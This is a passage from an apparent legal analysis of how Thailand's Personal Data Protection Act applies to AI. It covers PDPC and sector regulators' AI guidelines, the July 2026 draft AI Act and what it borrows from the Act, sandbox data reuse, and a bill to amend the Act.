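Section 16 gives the PDPC the power to issue guidance. The English translation of section 16(6) refers to guidelines with which controllers and processors "shall comply", which is the best textual argument for treating guidance as binding. However, the draft AI guidelines are expressly non-binding.

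The link to an existing duty is weaker for human intervention. Guidance can reasonably fill in the Act's open standards. For example, when a bank relies on legitimate interests to screen accounts for fraud, the PDPC could say that customers' rights are more likely to outweigh the bank's interest if no human checks the results. But a loan application rests on section 24(3), which requires only that the data be necessary, and the bank needs the applicant's income whether a clerk or a model processes it. The draft instead uses the right to rectification, calling for human intervention when someone objects to an AI output. Section 36 supports this if the underlying data is wrong, but not if the customer accepts the data and thinks the decision unfair.

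Regulators could enforce the AI guidelines indirectly. Tilleke & Gibbins expects them to assess businesses against the guidelines, and made a similar prediction about the PDPC's other draft guidelines in *Thailand's Public Consultation on Proposed PDPA Guidelines* (2026). If a bank had also broken the Act, an expert committee might treat its disregard of the guidelines as a reason for a higher fine. But the fines in sections 82 to 84 apply only to breaches of listed sections, and none of these requires human review, so a bank that had only ignored the guidelines would not be fined.

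The PDPC could instead require human review in a binding notification. A rejected applicant could then complain under section 73, but probably could not claim damages, because section 77 mentions only breaches of the Act. A bank could also argue that the notification creates a new right, even though section 16(4) allows only rules for carrying out the Act. On balance, a right to human review needs an amendment to the Act, although guidance can make existing duties more demanding.

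The news site Prachatai reported that a draft revision of the Act, meant to bring it into line with international standards, was open for comment in July 2026. It is unclear whether the draft includes a right concerning automated decisions. Thairath Online reported that the PDPC is also studying extra measures for high-risk AI systems, particularly those that process large amounts of children's data.

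### What the Bank of Thailand asks of lenders

Banks also have AI guidelines from their supervisor, the Bank of Thailand. The guidelines, dated 12 September 2025, cover financial institutions and payment providers, whether they build or buy a model, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Issues AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Service Providers* (2025). They make boards and senior managers accountable for decisions involving AI. Human oversight should increase with a system's risk and impact, and loan approval is one of the examples. Lenders should tell customers when they are dealing with AI and give them a way to reach staff. They should also check that training data is accurate and current, and comply with data protection law.

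These guidelines would help the stall owner, since she would know that AI was involved and could contact an employee. They also call for lenders to make AI results explainable, partly by documenting a model's inputs, outputs and parameters. But such documents mainly help the bank and its supervisor. The summary by Tilleke & Gibbins lists no right for a customer to see them or to have an employee reverse a refusal. The guidelines are also voluntary, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Thailand Issues New AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2025). Even so, a bank may take them more seriously than the PDPC's draft, because it deals with its supervisor regularly.

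There appears to be no public record of a Thai complaint, order or judgment about an automated decision. Baker McKenzie listed no enforcement action on AI, automated decisions or profiling, and the PDPC attributed its fines to neglect of data security in a June 2026 press release in RYT9. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that automated decisions cause no harm in Thailand. Someone like the stall owner may never learn that her refusal came from a model, and even if she does, the refusal alone gives her no grounds for a complaint under the Act.

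## How AI ethics documents and draft AI laws rely on the Act

Thai documents on AI rely on the Act in three ways. Some cite it as the rule to follow when an AI system handles personal data. Others copy its legal devices, such as liability without fault, for AI in general. A few would loosen it by letting organisations reuse personal data for AI in ways the Act now restricts. The draft AI Act of July 2026 seems to copy the Act in several places and loosen it in others.

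### Guidelines that cite the Act

The government issued an AI ethics guideline for its own agencies in 2019 and adopted guidelines for private developers in 2023, according to The Nation's *AI compliance and innovation*. The Act's main duties took effect only in June 2022, so before then an agency that misused personal data in an AI project faced little risk of penalties under it.

ETDA has since published governance guides for executives and for organisations that use generative AI, and other public bodies borrow from them. The National Statistical Office's generative AI policy of May 2026 takes its definition of AI from ETDA and its definitions of personal and sensitive data from the Act. The policy is stricter than the Act, forbidding staff to use personal data in generative AI without the person's consent. The Act has six alternatives to consent, including one for statistics, and a statistics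 office depends on them because the law requires people to answer a census. Another clause of the policy allows personal data in tools the office has approved, if its chief data officer agrees to each use. The two rules are hard to reconcile unless staff need both consent and approval.

The policy also bars staff from letting generative AI make high-risk decisions for them, such as legal, medical and financial decisions or those that affect people's rights. The Act has no such rule. Employees who ignore the policy may face disciplinary action, so it is more enforceable than most Thai AI guidance, but the policy gives no rights to the people whose data the office holds.

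The April 2026 AI guideline from the Office of the Consumer Protection Board cites the Act as the law on training models with consumers' data, and calls for protective measures and a clearly stated purpose. It also says staff must anonymise or pseudonymise personal data before adding it to a training set. Properly anonymised data falls outside the Act because nobody can identify the person, but pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name, is still personal data if someone can link the code back to the person.

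The difference matters because the Board plans to have software sort consumer complaints by subject and severity. A complaint about a botched eyelid operation may identify the patient without her name if it gives the date and names a clinic in a small town. The complaint is also health data, so replacing her name with a code would not remove the need for explicit consent or a section 26 exception.

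The telecom regulator's guidelines of 2 July 2026 are not binding and apply only to licensed operators. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Issues AI Guidelines for Telecom Services* (2026) explains that operators should read them alongside the Act and protect personal data with encryption, anonymisation and access controls. This mostly spells out the Act's existing duty to keep data secure. The more useful additions are that operators should explain which factors drive an AI system's decisions and let customers switch from a chatbot to a person. A customer refused a phone contract because of an AI system's decision might therefore be given a reason, but she could not require the operator to provide one.

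The PDPC's draft AI guidelines, which Tilleke & Gibbins also describe as non-binding, apply the Act to AI in more detail than any of these documents.

### The drafts before 2026, and two release dates

Two draft laws went to public hearing in 2022 and 2023. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, the national digital economy office's draft royal decree followed the EU AI Act's risk-based approach. ETDA's draft was meant to promote innovation through standards, data sharing and sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules.

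In May 2025 ETDA presented a set of principles instead of a bill, saying the EU-style drafts needed rethinking for Thailand. The principles, described in Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* (2025), would have regulators list high-risk uses of AI in secondary rules and foreign providers of high-risk AI appoint a Thai representative. People might also gain the right to know when AI is used, to get an explanation of its decisions and to contest them.

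The full draft followed in July 2026, but sources disagree about the day. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) gives 2 July, while Santirongyuth, Anurukwongkul and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Baker McKenzie, give 9 July. Most likely, the text came out on 2 July and the formal consultation opened a week later. Tun-atiruj's *Thailand draft AI bill blends EU-inspired framework with Thai regulatory approach* (2026) already described a copy on 7 July. The consultation closed on 14 August.

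The draft would ban AI that manipulates people through subliminal techniques or causes unfair discrimination on a broad scale by processing irrelevant data. Royal decrees would designate high-risk systems, whose providers and users would have further duties, such as keeping these systems under meaningful human control.

### What the draft AI Act appears to copy

The table compares the Act with the draft, using Tilleke & Gibbins' summary and the section numbers in comments sent to ETDA by BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. Similar wording suggests that the drafters borrowed from the Act, and the last column rates the strength of that inference.

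| Subject | The Act | Draft AI Act | Sign of borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Section 77: a controller or processor pays for damage from its breach, with or without fault | Section 62: liability for damage from violations, with or without fault, and joint | Strong |
| Foreign companies | Section 37(5): a representative in Thailand, with no limit of liability | Section 40: a coordinator in Thailand for high-risk AI, with no limit of liability | Strong |
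| Private use | Section 4(1): personal or household activity is exempt | Personal or household use by individuals is exempt | Moderate |
| Fines | Main ceilings of 1, 3 and 5 million baht | 1 to 5 million baht | Weak |

The sources disagree about how many defences to liability the draft contains, and the disagreement itself suggests that the draft copies the Act. Tilleke & Gibbins list three: force majeure, the victim's own act or omission, and compliance with an official order. BSA counts two. Section 77 of the Act has the same three defences but sets them out in two numbered paragraphs, with force majeure and the victim's conduct together in the first. If the draft has the same layout, both counts are correct.

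The draft AI law's main addition is joint liability. Suppose a hospital's X-ray model misses a case of tuberculosis because the vendor tested it badly and the hospital assigned nobody to oversee it. The patient probably has no claim under section 77 of the Act, because a wrong diagnosis is not in itself a breach of data protection law. Under section 62 of the draft, she could presumably claim the full amount from either the vendor or the hospital if both had violated the AI law.

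BSA wants section 62 deleted. It objects that the section sets no cap, does not require a party's own act to have caused the damage, and could make a cloud company pay for a customer's misuse that it could not see. BSA speaks for companies that would have to pay, but its objection is fair where the cloud company did nothing wrong. It is less persuasive where both companies broke the rules, because a patient can't easily find out whose mistake mattered more, and the companies can settle that between themselves. Section 62 also applies only when there is a violation, and there will be few duties to violate until royal decrees designate high-risk systems.

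The draft's clause on representatives may be the clearest case of borrowing from the Act. The GDPR and the EU's AI Act also require some foreign companies to appoint a representative, but neither uses the phrase "without any limitation of liability". BSA quotes that phrase from section 40 of the draft and asks ETDA to remove it. The Act requires most foreign controllers to appoint a representative on those terms, while the draft seems to apply them only to certain types of AI.

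The household exemption could equally have come from the GDPR, which has a similar one. The exemption suits data protection better than AI, because a family's address book can do little damage, while one person at home can now produce a convincing fake recording of a neighbour confessing to theft. It may not protect someone who posts the recording publicly, since the draft requires anyone who puts an AI-generated impersonation into a public system to disclose that it is artificial.

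The similarity in fines may be a coincidence, because 1 and 5 million baht are round numbers. But the drafters clearly did not base their fines on the EU's AI Act, where fines reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Thai draft is therefore weak against large companies, as the Personal Data Protection Act is.

It makes up for this with stronger orders. With the minister's approval, the regulator could ask a court to suspend a service or recall a product. If the provider still did not comply, the regulator could ask the court to order internet providers to block the system in Thailand. The Act provides no comparable power against a foreign service.

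The draft also applies more broadly abroad than the Act, because its section 3 covers any conduct that affects people in Thailand, even if the company neither serves nor monitors anyone there. However, it exempts research and development before a system is distributed or offered as a service. A company that scrapes Thai websites to train a model would probably be subject only to the Act at that stage, and the AI law would apply once it released the model.

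### Reusing personal data in a sandbox

Inside a sandbox, the 2025 principles would relax the limits that section 21 of the Act places on new uses of personal data. A company could develop AI with personal data collected for other purposes if the project served the public interest and the company had an agreement with the agency supervising the sandbox. Participants acting in good faith would not face penalties for harm caused during the trial but would remain liable for damages.

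The 2026 draft keeps the sandbox. It also includes provisions on data reuse, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Electronic Transactions Development Agency opened consultation on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). It is unclear whether these provisions keep the 2025 conditions or add safeguards such as pseudonymisation or a right to opt out.

Suppose a public hospital wants to train a tuberculosis model on ten years of old X-rays. Section 21 would allow this in a sandbox, because it accepts a new purpose that another law permits. Section 26, which covers health data such as these scans, is a harder obstacle. Its public-interest exception covers only what is necessary to comply with a law, and a sandbox would allow the reuse without requiring it. Unless the AI law expressly overrides section 26, the hospital would probably still need each patient's explicit consent or another exception.

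Civil liability also protects patients less than it seems to. If the sandbox makes the reuse lawful, a patient cannot claim damages under section 77 for the reuse itself, only for a separate breach such as a leak. And if the protection from penalties extends to fines under the Act, the PDPC could not fine the hospital for that leak.

The timing adds to the risk. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, measures on launching AI products would take effect as soon as the law is published, while those on risk control, supervision and serious incidents would take effect 180 days later. If the sandbox belongs to the first group, companies could start reusing personal data about six months before the law's own controls applied.

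### The data-sharing proposal

The draft AI Act would also build data-sharing infrastructure through the Big Data Institute, a public organisation. The rules for sharing would come largely from a separate law, whose principles the institute put out for comment from 31 July to 31 August 2026. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Launches Public Consultation on Draft Data-Sharing Law* (2026) describes a central platform that government agencies would have to connect to.

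A company could request government data for research and development. The institute would check its security, privacy and data governance before forwarding the request to the agency that holds the data, and a new committee would settle disputes. When one agency asked another for data, the holder would consider whether sharing was lawful, necessary and proportionate, and answer within 90 days. In an emergency, the digital economy minister could require companies to hand over data, with personal data kept to the minimum necessary.

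This could change what the Act allows without amending it. A mobile operator that receives an emergency order to hand over location records has a legal duty to comply, which section 24(6) already treats as a lawful basis. A start-up that requests welfare records to train a fraud model has no such duty, so it would still need its own lawful basis for using them.

The institute's checks would cover the company receiving the data, but the agency supplying it may be the weaker point. Sivakorn and colleagues found agencies that publish ID numbers on their own websites, and such agencies may not notice ID numbers in a dataset they send to a start-up.

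The draft AI Act is stricter than the Personal Data Protection Act on sending data abroad. Section 50 would let the national AI committee require some AI services used by state agencies and critical infrastructure to process data in Thailand. The critics of TH-AI Passport wanted such a rule. BSA opposes it, partly because security tools detect new attacks by comparing data from many countries. That is a good argument for threat detection, but it doesn't show that a chatbot for civil servants needs to run abroad.

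### User rights and the PDPC's place

The 2026 draft seems to keep at least some of the user rights in the 2025 principles. Digital Policy Alert lists provisions in the draft on the rights of people affected by high-risk AI, but it is unclear whether these still include notice, an explanation and a way to contest a decision.

Even if they do, the Khon Kaen stall owner whose bank refused her a loan may not benefit. According to BSA, section 35 allows high-risk designations for systems that affect national security, health, the environment, energy, communications, transport or public utilities. The list omits lending and hiring, which are standard examples of high-risk AI elsewhere. BSA suggests replacing these broad sectors with specific uses, such as decisions on jobs, credit, healthcare and housing. This would reduce the burden on BSA's members and protect the stall owner better than the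 current list does.

People subject to government systems might gain more. *Governance Meets Reality* (Tanaset, 2026) lists ethical impact assessments and a public registry for government AI among the draft's proposals. These would be most valuable for policing and surveillance, where the Act requires little beyond data security, provided the registry covers those systems.

The PDPC seems to have no special role. Tanaset describes a national AI committee and says ETDA would have the enforcement powers, while Rajah & Tann's *Thailand's Proposed AI Law* (2026) finds that no single regulator is clearly designated and expects sector regulators to write much of the detail. The PDPC would keep its powers under the Act, because section 3 preserves the Act's rules on collecting, using and disclosing data alongside more specific laws. The aviation regulator, ETDA and the PDPC could therefore all have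 authority over a face-recognition gate at an airport.

The draft and the Act are likely to overlap on contracts too. Sections 48 and 49 of the draft would let the national committee dictate contract terms for AI services supplied to government and critical infrastructure, including terms on sending data abroad. BSA warns that these terms could conflict with the Act, which already regulates such transfers. Requiring ETDA and the committee to consult the PDPC before setting the terms would avoid much of the problem.

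### The bill to amend the Act

A separate bill from members of the House of Representatives would change the Act itself. Parliament consulted on it from 16 July to 15 August 2026. Baker McKenzie (2026) lists four changes: a definition of "government agency", an exemption for anticorruption work, a new structure for the lawful bases and a wider public-interest basis. None of them creates a right concerning automated decisions.

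For ordinary personal data, the bill would make consent one basis among several, as in the GDPR. The Act now treats consent as the rule and the other bases as exceptions, which the bill's sponsors say makes compliance inflexible, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. For AI developers, the change would be smaller than it sounds, because companies can already rely on legitimate interests instead of consent. But other parts of the Act, including the notice rules in section 25, depend on the current structure. If the bill doesn't reword them, scrapers' duties to notify people could become even harder to work out.

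The wider public-interest basis would cover disclosures that agencies must make under laws such as the Official Information Act of 1997. It might give a district office firmer grounds for publishing a list of people who received disaster relief. It would not give a crawler's operator a lawful basis for copying the list, though crawlers would probably find more personal data online. Lists of people who receive disability allowances would remain a problem, because the new structure applies only to general personal data.

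The anticorruption exemption would matter most to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. If the commission used a model to search officials' bank records and land holdings for unexplained wealth, most of the Act would no longer apply to that work. There is a good case for not warning suspects that they are under investigation, but a weaker one for removing the duty to keep data accurate, since a wrong match could put an innocent official's relatives under suspicion.

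### Does Thailand need a separate AI law?

Galvez reported in July 2026 that the PDPC's chair thinks the Act already gives organisations an enforceable framework for AI that processes personal data. According to PostToday, Pachara Naripthaphan argued more broadly in September for relying on existing laws first. He wants standards that vary with risk but sees no need to rush into strict legislation.

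Advertising gives this view some support. The Consumer Protection Board didn't need an AI act to require labels on AI-made or AI-edited images that could mislead buyers about a product; it used a 1979 law, according to Tilleke & Gibbins.

However, the chair's argument covers only AI that processes personal data, and many harms from AI don't involve personal data. Protecting passengers from a self-driving bus that brakes too late, for example, requires rules on testing and recalls rather than privacy notices. Existing law can also block useful AI. The Transport Ministry's regulations make no provision for autonomous vehicles, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand plans AI legislation to boost adoption and governance*.

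The Act covers only some synthetic media. A fake video of a living politician arguably contains her personal data, but a fake video of a collapsing dam, which could cause more panic, does not. The draft AI Act would require developers to put machine-readable marks on generated images, audio and video. People who publish AI-made content on certain subjects, including national security, elections and investments, would have to disclose that AI made it, and platforms would have to label it and provide a way to report it.

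These examples justify a separate law for product safety and synthetic media, but they don't show that the present draft is the right one, since it leaves most of its important duties to later decrees. They also give the PDPC no reason to delay, because a company that trains a model on patients' records already needs a lawful basis.

### Where the bills stand

Next, ETDA is to revise the draft AI Act, the ministry is to seek the Cabinet's approval in principle, and parliament is to consider it. Rajah & Tann estimated that it would take effect in six to twenty-four months. Tanaset described Cabinet review as still pending in August 2026, and no Cabinet decision appears to have followed. There also appears to be no record of a House vote on the bill to amend the Act.

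The government is planning trials before either bill has passed. In September 2026 it approved strategies for its next national AI action plans that include an AI governance sandbox, according to MLex's *Thailand advances national AI plans with cloud, governance sandbox strategies* (2026). If that sandbox opens before the AI law passes, its participants will have to follow the Act's ordinary rules on reusing personal data.
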